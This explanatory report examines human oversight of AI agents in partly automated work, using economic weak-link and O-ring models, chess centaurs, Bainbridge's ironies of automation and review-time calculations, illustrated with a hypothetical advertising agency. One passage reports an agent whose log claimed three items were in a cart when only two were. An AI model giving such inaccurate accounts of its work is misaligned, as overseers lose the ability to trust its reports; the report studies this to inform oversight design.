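# Human oversight of AI in partly automated work: do people cover its weakest abilities, or become the limit themselves?

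## What people supply when AI does only part of a job

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system's work, check it, step into it or override it. Most oversight happens in partly automated workflows, where an AI system does some of the steps and people do or check the rest. It has become more demanding with AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, such as opening files, browsing websites and running programs, without a person directing each one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human oversight is a main safeguard in the European Union's AI Act, under which overseers are expected to notice anomalies, interpret outputs and reverse or disregard them when necessary.

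People remain in these workflows because the abilities of AI systems are uneven. Mitchell and colleagues describe systems built on large language models as having abilities that nobody programmed or foresaw, that work unreliably and that fail in unfamiliar ways. In a job with many steps, one such failure can spoil the whole result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology firm an agent that works in a web browser, Magentic-UI. One task was to collect every tuna appetizer on a recipe site into an alphabetised file with links. Of the ten completed attempts, five were wrong and only one was fully right. In most of the wrong attempts, the agent had not scrolled down to a section of appetizers whose heading was already on the screen. The researchers chose tasks that the agent sometimes failed,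 so these figures don't show how often agents fail in general. But it is common for an agent that can search a site and build a file to fail the whole job because it misses an easy step.

The weak link is the step or ability whose poor quality limits the quality of the whole result. Economists have built this idea into O-ring and weak-link models of production. A person provides human cover by supplying an ability that the AI system lacks or has only unreliably.

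### Verification, context memory and client judgment

Suppose a small agency runs online advertising for shops, and an AI agent prepares each client's monthly report. The agent pulls the figures, draws the charts and writes the commentary, and an account manager does the rest.

One month the report shows a jump in sales. The manager compares the total with the shop's own records and finds that the agent counted refunded orders as sales. This is verification, which means finding out whether a piece of AI output is correct and fit for use.

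People can supply context memory, which is knowledge of past decisions, preferences and circumstances that the written task doesn't include. In another month, the figures are right but include wholesale orders. The manager remembers that the client asked by phone in the spring to leave those out, a request nobody wrote down.

A third report is correct and follows every past request, but it is twelve pages long. The shop's owner will read only one page, on a phone, and wants to know whether to keep spending. The manager shortens the report and puts a recommendation at the top. This takes client judgment, the ability to judge what the person being served needs and will accept.

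The remedy depends on which ability is missing. Anyone with the shop's records and enough time can verify a sales total. A written note could replace the manager's memory of the phone call, if somebody thinks to write it. Client judgment is harder to replace, since there may be no settled answer to look up. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this even when the user and the client were the same person. Participants' idea of a correct answer was subjective and shifted as the agent worked, and some changed the plan after seeing what the system presented as its final answer. The researchers expect human review to stay important for that reason even as models improve.

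Records from real use suggest a similar division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) but about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

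Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python supplies both context, by stating exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and verification, by catching the case it mishandles at month-end.

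The comparison is limited because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user. Nobody observed whether the work was useful afterwards. The gap between novices and the rest is wide enough to take seriously, but its exact size depends on those ratings.

### Where the person stands in the work

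The phrase "human in the loop" covers several different jobs. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the person prevents harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person provides feedback for training.

The account manager may review every report before it goes out, but this workload grows with every client. Reading only a sample, say one report in ten, and releasing the rest takes less time. The sample gives an estimate of how often reports go wrong, but the manager can correct only the reports in it.

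Under escalation, the AI system or a rule passes selected cases to a person. For example, the agency might hold back any report in which sales moved by more than a fifth, and the manager would review only those reports. A silent defect, an error that sets off no alarm and passes the routine checks, never reaches the manager. If it is still in the report at handover, it becomes an escaped error.

The manager can also take over the controls when the agent gets stuck, such as on an advertising platform's login page, and hand them back afterwards. Or the two can plan together before the work begins, with the agent proposing steps and the manager striking out the wholesale orders. Joint planning uses context memory before the agent makes an error, but it does little about errors the agent makes later while carrying out the plan.

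Real systems combine these. In Magentic-UI, the user can edit the plan, take over the live browser, approve any irreversible action and check the final answer, which comes with a summary of the process. But more points of contact do not guarantee more scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep clicking to let an agent continue stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also stress that the user has to both get something done and supervise the agent doing it.

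People can also miss errors when they review an agent's account of its work instead of the work itself. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed this in one run, where a participant ordering food believed an entry in the agent's log that three items were in the cart, although the cart in the browser held two.

### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers use two terms for the ways a person in any of these positions can fail to catch an error. Complacency is monitoring a usually reliable system less than its remaining errors warrant, as when the account manager skims the twelfth report after eleven without errors. Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. For example, the agent writes that sales fell because of the season, and the manager approves the commentary without checking whether the shop's website was down that month.

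Automation bias differs from complacency in that it concerns what a person does with the machine's answer, rather than how often and how closely they look at it. A manager who reads every line of every report is not complacent, but may still accept the agent's explanation without checking it.

The literature distinguishes automation bias from complacency less clearly. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, gives the standard definition of automation bias, from Mosier and colleagues, which includes omission and commission errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error is following a wrong recommendation. But *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on complacency, also lists omissions and commissions among the results of complacency. It defines complacency as monitoring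 an automated system less often than some norm requires, with performance failing as a result.

That norm is awkward because someone who rarely checks a system that rarely errs may be dividing limited time sensibly. An observer who doesn't know the error rate can't tell sensible use of time from complacency.

The conditions that favour complacency are clearer. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians using decision support are more prone to it when the system has generally been reliable or when they are at the end of a shift. It also reports that automation bias seems strongest when the system indicates that a case is normal. Both patterns are a problem for escalation, which relies on the system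 to flag abnormal cases and on people who have other work to do. Experiments have since measured how much reviewers miss under such conditions.

### The centaur, in chess and after

The hope that people and machines will cover for each other's weaknesses owes a great deal to chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, wrote in a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books that he had proposed people and computers play as partners because each was strong where the other was weak. In 1998 he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match of "advanced chess", with each player using a PC running chess software. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov attributed the draw to the machine, which he said had nullified his advantage in calculating tactics.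 The software was covering for the human players, and it helped Topalov more because he was weaker at calculation.

"Freestyle" tournaments then admitted any combination of people and computers. In the 2005 tournament hosted by the website Playchess, teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. Two American amateurs using three computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters and teams with more computing power. Kasparov credited their process, saying they were skilled at directing the computers to look deeply into the right positions. Players came to call such a team a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth, and the word now means any person and AI system working together on one task.

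How much the people added is less certain than the story suggests. For the 2013 analysis *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later chess engine to grade moves from eight freestyle tournaments held from 2005 to 2008, and from games that computers played alone in the same years. The freestyle teams chose the engine's preferred move far more often than the computers did, and had 85 of the 100 best performances on that measure. But their average error per move was slightly larger than the computers'.

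Then the engines improved, and in 2017 one playing alone won a freestyle tournament in which the best centaur came third. Humans also came to add less in correspondence chess, which permits engines and allows nearly unlimited time. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a single win. In 2017 Edwards could still beat a leading opponent with a prepared move that lay beyond the engines' search horizon. He thinks that since engines adopted neural networks, the human partner's main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring in locked positions.

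Draws between players with similar engines show only that one person's contribution seldom outweighs another's, and each person may still add something. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) made a more direct comparison in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, following the same players through conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. They concluded that adopting AI made people's traditional competitive abilities obsolete.

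Chess suits machines because everything relevant is on the board and the rules settle who won. A chess engine never needs to recall a phone call or judge what a client will accept. Still, the precedent worries people in other trades. According to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that software engineering is now in its own "centaur phase", which may be "very brief", perhaps only a few years.

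### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out the case against relying on people to cover for machines. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties and little support. Their main duties are to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

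Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, just when something has gone wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual. Knowledge of the process also develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Manual operators would also come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the current state of the plant, but someone who must step in suddenly has had no such time. Automation therefore erodes what this report calls the operator's context memory.

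Watching an automated system is no easier. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. In an early description of a silent defect, Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is out of hand.

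Bainbridge's deepest objection is that the designer installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow those decisions in real time, so he can judge only whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was inadequate for the task in the first place, it is not a good basis for judging acceptability either. Bainbridge called this checking role "an impossible task".

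She proposed remedies, including a short period of manual control in every shift, simulator practice, and computers that make decisions using methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues now apply the idea to AI agents, arguing that prolonged use wears down the very capacities that oversight needs.

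Only some of this applies to the advertising agency. The half-hour limit may matter little there, because the account manager can put a monthly report aside until the next morning, and reading a document is unlike watching a dial that never moves. Two other problems matter more: checking work that one could not have done oneself, and losing familiarity with the figures, since a manager who no longer compiles them has fewer chances to learn what normal ones look like.

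The other difficulty is that people have a limited attention budget, meaning the hours of careful human work available for covering and checking. Suppose the manager has six such hours a day and a proper review takes 45 minutes. The agency can then send out eight fully checked reports a day, whether the agent needs an hour to write one or a minute. The manager has become the binding constraint, the factor that must improve before the total result can. Reviewing faster would raise the number of reports but might let through the errors the review was meant to catch. The question is therefore both whether human cover removes the limit that the AI's weakest ability sets on quality and how it affects the amount of work that gets done.

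## When human cover removes a weak link: models of production

Economic models of production suggest that a person can remove a weak link in quality. Their predictions about the amount of work differ, largely because they rest on different assumptions about human time.

### Two rules for combining quality

Under the minimum rule, the whole is only as good as its worst part, so improving any other part achieves nothing. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a theory of why some countries are so much richer than others, uses a milder version of this rule. Problems at one point in a production chain can cut output substantially when the inputs are complements, meaning that plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another.

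*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) multiplies the qualities instead. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned in a cold launch. Kremer defined a worker's quality at a task, q, as the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who works perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. Leaving capital aside, expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. A zero on any task makes the product worthless, and small shortfalls compound, so ten tasks at 0.95 leave only about 60% of the full value.

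Suppose the agent producing the advertising agency's monthly report scores 0.99 on pulling the figures, 0.98 on the charts and 0.98 on the commentary, but 0.70 on context memory and 0.80 on client judgment. The minimum rule gives the report its lowest score, 0.70. The O-ring rule multiplies the scores, so the report gets 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.80, or about 0.53, even though three of the five scores are close to perfect.

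The gap between the two results depends on how much the mistakes overlap. Suppose each score is the chance of getting that part right, and any mistake spoils the report. Kremer assumed that different workers' mistakes are independent, which here means that 53% of reports are sound. If the mistakes overlap as much as possible, as they might if a few unusual clients caused them all, 70% of reports are sound, the same as under the minimum rule. If no report contains more than one mistake, only 45% are sound. An agency that knows only the five scores can't narrow the range beyond 45% to 70%.

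Kremer also assumed that quantity cannot replace quality within a production chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. This assumption fits well when an agent lacks context. If nobody has told the agent about the client's phone call, running it five times produces five reports that include the wholesale orders.

### Adding a person

Now suppose the account manager can supply context memory and client judgment at 0.97 each.

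| What the manager covers | Context memory | Client judgment | O-ring rule | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Client judgment only | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Context memory only | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Under the minimum rule, covering client judgment alone doesn't raise the report's score, because context memory still limits it to 0.70. Under the O-ring rule, any cover helps, and it helps more when the other parts are good. Better client judgment adds 0.11 to the score if the agent is still guessing at context, and 0.16 if the manager also supplies the context. Kremer used this property to explain why firms bring highly skilled workers together. A worker who rarely makes mistakes adds the most to a firm whose other workers rarely make them either. By the same reasoning, a better agent makes good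 human cover more valuable, at least until the agent can do the covered parts itself.

In this example, human cover removes the weak links. The manager's own two scores of 0.97 are now the lowest of the five, and even a flawless agent would raise the total only from 0.89 to 0.94.

The models also help show where in the process the person should work. In one variant of Kremer's model, production runs in stages and workers can spot a spoiled item before anyone puts more work into it. The most skilled workers then take the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most value. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt, if the work was acceptable, added the face and hands. A manager who finishes an agent's draft is in Rembrandt's position, except that little is lost by discarding the draft, and wasting the manager's time matters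 more. That favours giving the agent some of the context at the start, since one sentence about wholesale orders can save the manager from reviewing a report that was wrong from the beginning.

### The ceiling on speed

Suppose the agency's reports are now short enough for the manager to cover one in 15 minutes, with 5 minutes for context and 10 for checking and client judgment. In an eight-hour day with no other work, the manager can pass 32 reports. The qualities of the steps still multiply to give the quality of each report, but the number of reports that go out follows the minimum rule. It is the smaller of the number the agent can write and the number the manager can pass.

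If a person working alone needs 90 minutes for a report, the arrangement is at most six times as fast. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the general form of this limit. Let H be the minutes the job takes unaided, P the minutes spent specifying it for the AI, L the minutes spent waiting and V the minutes spent checking. The speed-up is at most H / (P + L + V). This is a version of Amdahl's law from computing, under which the part of a job that a faster machine cannot speed up limits the speed-up of the whole. If the manager had to wait five minutes for each draft, the agency's limit would fall from 6 to 4.5. The formula gives a best case because it leaves out the time spent repairing faulty drafts.

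The ceiling shows which improvements matter. If a file of client preferences cut the time for context from five minutes per report to two, the manager could pass 40 reports a day instead of 32. A second manager would double the number.

The agency could also send the agent's reports out unchecked. If the scores are chances of success and mistakes are independent, about 29 of the manager's 32 reports are sound and 3 are flawed. An agent that sent out 100 a day on its own would deliver 53 sound reports and 47 flawed ones. Whether the extra sound reports are worth the extra flawed ones depends on how much harm a flawed report does to the agency and its clients.

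Lijo's ceiling takes the checking time as given. It does not show how long a sensible person would check, or whether that time should shrink as the agent improves.

### What happens as the reviewer gets busier

The figure of 32 reports a day assumes that a new report is always ready when the manager finishes the last one. In practice reports arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others, so they wait in a queue. Queueing theory has a standard formula for the simplest case, in which one person handles jobs in order of arrival and both the arrivals and the checking times are random:

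mean time in the system = mean checking time / (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the manager's working time that arriving reports take up. At 80%, about 26 reports a day, the average report spends 15 / 0.20 = 75 minutes on the manager's desk, an hour of it waiting. At 95%, about 30 reports a day, it spends 15 / 0.05 = 300 minutes there, so fewer than five extra reports a day quadruple the time. The average number of reports on the desk, utilisation / (1 − utilisation), rises from 4 to 19.

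The delay grows quickly because the manager cannot save idle time for later. A free half-hour in the morning does not help when six reports arrive together in the afternoon, and a busier manager has fewer quiet periods to catch up. If the reports require 100% of the manager's time, the average delay has no limit.

These are long-run averages, and a queue that started empty every morning would not build up to a 300-minute average within one working day. More regular work would also shorten the average wait for a check, which would halve if every check took exactly 15 minutes. But the agency's arrivals may well be more bunched than random ones, because monthly reports fall due together. Escalations can bunch too, for example if an advertising platform changes its data format and every report triggers the same rule on the same morning.

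A manager in this position has a strong incentive to skim. At 30 reports a day, cutting the check from 15 minutes to 10 reduces the average time a report spends in the system from 300 minutes to about 27. The client sees the faster service immediately, but the formula leaves out the errors that a ten-minute check misses.

### Where the freed time goes

So far the agency has used the time the agent frees to produce more reports, but it could use that time to produce better ones. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some tasks at a given quality, the worker's time goes to the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

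In the agency, suppose that spending 30 minutes on each report instead of 15 would halve the manager's errors, raising both scores from 0.97 to 0.985. With the same eight hours of attention a day, the manager would pass 16 reports at 0.92 instead of 32 at 0.89. Few agencies would make that trade for routine reports, though one with 16 demanding clients might.

Because workers can move time from one task to another, automating one task changes the value of automating the others. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may need to automate several tasks at once or none, even when the machines improve smoothly. At the agency, for example, the manager might need an uninterrupted half-hour for a call with each client, while the charts and the commentary each take a quarter of an hour. Automating only the charts would slightly lower their quality without freeing enough time for the call, whereas automating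 both would free the full half-hour.

They also find that partial automation can raise workers' income by increasing the value of the bottleneck tasks they still do. Exposure indices, which estimate an occupation's risk by adding up, task by task, how much of it AI could do, would then overstate how many people lose their work.

The fixed amount of time is a strong assumption. In a follow-up, *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026), workers can choose to put extra time into tasks they enjoy. An hourly contract can set a minimum time for a task but cannot stop people from doing more of it, so two jobs with the same payroll can differ in how many hours people work and how they spend them. This voluntary time would expand the attention budget only if people liked checking. A manager who prefers writing may spend it polishing the agent's commentary.

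### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can have each step of a job done by a person or by AI. When AI does several consecutive steps, they form a chain, and a person checks only the final output. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, and AI fetches the data, runs the analysis and drafts a report. The scientist checks the draft before presenting it but does not check the data or the analysis separately.

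A longer chain needs fewer checks but is less likely to succeed, because every step in it has to go right. If a check takes t minutes and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the chain works with probability q₁ × … × qₙ. When it fails, the person runs it again and checks again. The expected human time is therefore

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

A chain that works one time in four needs four checks on average.

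This can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that it does badly. Demirer and colleagues work through three steps in a row:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI's attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive, reliable for AI | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Hard for AI | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| Easy for AI | 8 | 4 | 0.90 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the slow step and the hard one, and AI should do only the easy one, which takes 35.4 units of human time in total. If AI does all three in a chain and a person checks only the final result, the human time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6 units. AI fails at the hard step 70% of the time, but including that step in the chain allows a quick check at the end to replace the 25 units a person would spend on the slow step.

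The order of the steps also matters. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, and the job takes 28 units of human time. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, one check can cover both, and the total falls to about 24. A job therefore gains less from AI when the steps AI does badly are scattered than when they are grouped together.

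As AI improves, the best arrangement can change abruptly. Small gains in reliability may have little effect for a long time, until one more makes a longer chain of AI steps worthwhile and several human checkpoints disappear at once.

At the agency, a 10-minute check of the agent's three strong steps takes 10 / 0.951, or about 10.5 minutes, once repeats are counted. The manager's 5 minutes for context bring the total to 15.5. The formula gives a misleadingly lower total of 10 / 0.666, or 15.0 minutes, if the agent guesses at the context as well, because it assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Retrying can fix random slips, but an agent that doesn't know about the phone call will include the wholesale orders on every attempt until somebody tells it.

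The model also assumes that the final check always recognises a failure and takes no longer for a long chain than a short one. Demirer and colleagues note that they could add some checking time for each extra step without changing the basic result, provided the added time was less than the step would take on its own. The assumption of perfect recognition is harder to relax. If the agent counts refunded orders as sales in its first step, the finished commentary can look fine, and the manager will find the error only by going back to the shop's records.

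In the short-run model, the firm buys as much human time as the work requires at a fixed wage. The model has no limit on hours and no queue, so the firm tries to keep down the cost of human attention but never runs out of it.

Demirer and colleagues tested some of the model's predictions by combining task descriptions for occupations and business processes with data on how people use Anthropic's AI. AI did consecutive steps far more often than chance would produce, and it was more likely to do the same kind of step when it also did the steps next to it. A language model had ordered the tasks within occupations, but AI's steps were also consecutive in the business processes, which practitioners had ordered. This is decent evidence that people hand over work in blocks. It doesn't test the time formula, because the data cover which steps AI does but not how long people spend checking them.

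### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the limit on human time at the centre of a model of the whole economy. They compare two costs for each kind of work. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on people's time and experience. Together the two costs divide work into four zones, which the agency can illustrate:

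| Zone | Automating it | Verifying it | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Cheap | Affordable | Adding up a month's sales, which the manager can compare with the shop's records |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Cheap | Unaffordable | Explaining why sales fell, when confirming the reason would take weeks of experiments |
| Human Artisan Zone | Hard | Affordable | Persuading a client to renew a contract |
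| Pure Tacit Zone | Hard | Unaffordable | Sensing how much bad news a client can take at once |

Human cover works well in the Safe Industrial Zone. The authors point out that the first widely used AI products, such as chat, images and short code, produced output that people could check in seconds. They expect the Runaway Risk Zone to grow as agents take on longer tasks with higher stakes. A firm that deploys unchecked work there keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk, so it may deploy that work even when doing so is bad for everyone else. The authors also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink as AI takes over the junior work through which people learn to judge, and they warn that AI systems checking other AI systems may miss the same errors.

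The model's pessimistic forecast depends on how slowly the time needed for verification falls. Human hours are limited, but how much work a reviewer can check in an hour depends on what they have to look at. If the agent linked every figure to the orders behind it, the manager could check the total much faster, with no change in human biology. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in this kind of tool. Their forecast of a widening gap assumes that such gains won't keep pace with what agents can do, which is an empirical question the model does not settle.

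*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea of weak links to economic growth. In its model, total output can't exceed the output of the last task, even if the output of every other task is infinite. People improve slowly at the tasks they do, while machines' productivity has historically grown at least three percentage points a year faster. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, US growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI lets the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links. The numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti estimated the history of automation by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research, which they call a "heroic measurement".

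### The ceiling in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark provides data for the speed-up formula. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. On 220 of them, experts compared AI systems' work with a professional's without being told which was which. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that leading models could complete them roughly a hundred times faster than people, though The Decoder noted that this figure counts only the time the model runs.

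The benchmark paper also considers an expert who has the model try the task, reviews the result and does the task themselves if the result isn't good enough. Lijo reworked the paper's numbers for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and reviewing it took the expert 109 minutes. Graders preferred the draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time.

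If the expert tries the model once and redoes the 61% of tasks where the draft fails, the average task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one passes, the chain formula gives 113.5 / 0.39, or about 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast. Even if every draft passed the first time, the speed-up would be limited to 3.6 times because reviewing each draft would still take the expert 109 minutes. An instant model would raise that limit only to 3.7.

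The review time is the least certain of these inputs. It comes from graders who were ranking two or more pieces of work and writing detailed reasons, and someone who only had to accept or reject a draft might be quicker. The acceptance rate may also be too strict, since a draft can be good enough without beating an expert's. Either error would mean that the true speed-up is larger than calculated. But the prompts in GDPval contained the full context of each task. At work somebody has to find and supply that context, as the account manager does, and the formula should include that time too. The calculation also assumes that reviewers miss nothing.

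These figures describe 2025, and models have since improved a great deal. Digital Applied's *GPT-5.5 Complete Guide* (2026) reports a GDPval score of 84.9% for that model, which was released in April 2026. With GPT-5's drafting and review times, this score would make the expert about 2.3 times as fast with one try and 3.0 times as fast with repeated tries. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because GPT-5.5's score includes ties and GPT-5's 39% does not. Still, it shows that once most drafts pass, reviewing them takes more of the expert's time than redoing the failed ones, which was the main constraint when most drafts failed.

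OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article about the model's results on another benchmark. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model took about 40 minutes per task in simulations of computer tasks, compared with 75 for an earlier model. The faster speed shortens the wait for a draft but doesn't change the time needed to review it.

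People also still need to redo some of the work AI does. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for employees.

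## How much checking pays, and what slips through: models of review

A reviewer who spends longer reading a draft will usually find more of its errors, but the next draft has to wait. The choice of how long to check therefore affects how many errors reach the client.

### What another minute of checking is worth

Lijo, an independent researcher who also works on AI software, treats checking as a search. Suppose a draft contains a defect with probability q, and a person who looks steadily takes k minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding it within V minutes is

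1 − exp(−V/k)

If k is 5, a five-minute check finds 63% of defects, a ten-minute check 86% and a fifteen-minute check 95%. Each extra minute finds fewer defects than the one before.

The core mathematics comes from search theory. Bernard Koopman set out this detection law in a 1946 report for the US Navy, and in 1957 he worked out how best to distribute a limited search effort. Lijo credits Koopman with both results and presents only their application to AI as new.

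Let R be the minutes it takes to repair a defect that the reviewer finds, and c the minutes that a defect costs if it escapes. Finding it saves c − R minutes. At the start of a check, each minute has a chance of about q/k of turning up a defect, so that minute saves q(c − R)/k minutes on average. Checking pays only if this is more than the one minute it costs, which means

q > k / (c − R)

Suppose correcting and apologizing for a flawed report takes the advertising agency ten hours (c = 600 minutes), while repairing it before sending takes 10 minutes. With k at 5, the break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If fewer than 0.85% of the agent's drafts contain a defect, the account manager should send them out unread.

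After V minutes of checking, the share of drafts with a defect still undiscovered is q × exp(−V/k). By the same reasoning, another minute is not worthwhile once this share has fallen to 0.85%, so the best checking time is k × ln(q / 0.85%).

| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
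| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

The last column hardly changes because a well-calibrated reviewer, one who knows the AI's true error rate, stops checking when the remaining risk falls to the same level, however high it was at the start. A better AI therefore saves this reviewer time, but about as many errors slip through until the AI is good enough to need no checking.

Easier checking saves time and reduces missed errors. If links from the figures to the orders cut k to 2.5 minutes, the best check of a draft from the 20% agent would take 9.6 minutes instead of 15.8, and the reviewer would miss half as many errors.

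### The cost of trusting too much

If 20% of drafts have a defect but a run of good reports has convinced the manager that only 2% do, the manager checks each draft for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8. The manager also makes fewer repairs, so each report takes about 12 minutes less. But ten times as many errors escape, 8.5% instead of 0.85%, and the extra ones cause a loss of about 46 minutes per report. The agency and its clients together therefore have a net loss of 33.5 minutes per report, although the manager's timesheet shows a saving of 12.

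Too much suspicion loses less time than too little. If the true error rate is 2% and the manager believes it is 20%, the unnecessary checking wastes about 7 minutes per report, after subtracting the time saved by catching a few extra errors.

These amounts depend on the exponential curve, but Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never gains in quality and never looks slower. The paper's only test of this prediction used AI reviewers, so applying it to people is still conjecture.

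A manager who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. If the rate were 0.85%, the chance of finding no defects in 352 drafts would be 0.9915 to the power 352, or just under 5%. The agency would therefore need 352 clean audits in a row on this kind of report for the usual 95% confidence.

Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.4%, less than half the threshold, would have about a three-in-four chance of producing at least one defect in 352 drafts. Auditing 352 drafts is also enough only if the audits find every defect. A ten-minute check misses 14% of them, so the agency would need about 410 clean checks of that kind.

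### When attention runs short

The manager in the earlier example spent 5 minutes on context and 10 on checking for each report, and so could finish 32 reports in an eight-hour day. Suppose 20% of drafts contain a defect before checking. The manager can send out more reports only by checking each one for less time.

| Check per report | Reports a day | Errors that escape | Flawed reports a day |
|---|---|---|---|
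| 15.8 minutes | 23 | 0.85% | 0.2 |
| 10 minutes | 32 | 2.7% | 0.9 |
| 5 minutes | 48 | 7.4% | 3.5 |
| 2 minutes | 68 | 13.4% | 9 |

Repairs would reduce these outputs to about 29 reports a day with a ten-minute check and 63 with a two-minute one. Even so, cutting the check from 10 minutes to 2 roughly doubles the output and multiplies the number of flawed reports by ten. At 600 minutes per repair, fixing one day's flawed reports would then take about 90 hours. With the two-minute check, two-thirds of the agent's defects reach clients, so the agent's weakest ability again limits the quality of the reports, even though a person still looks at every one.

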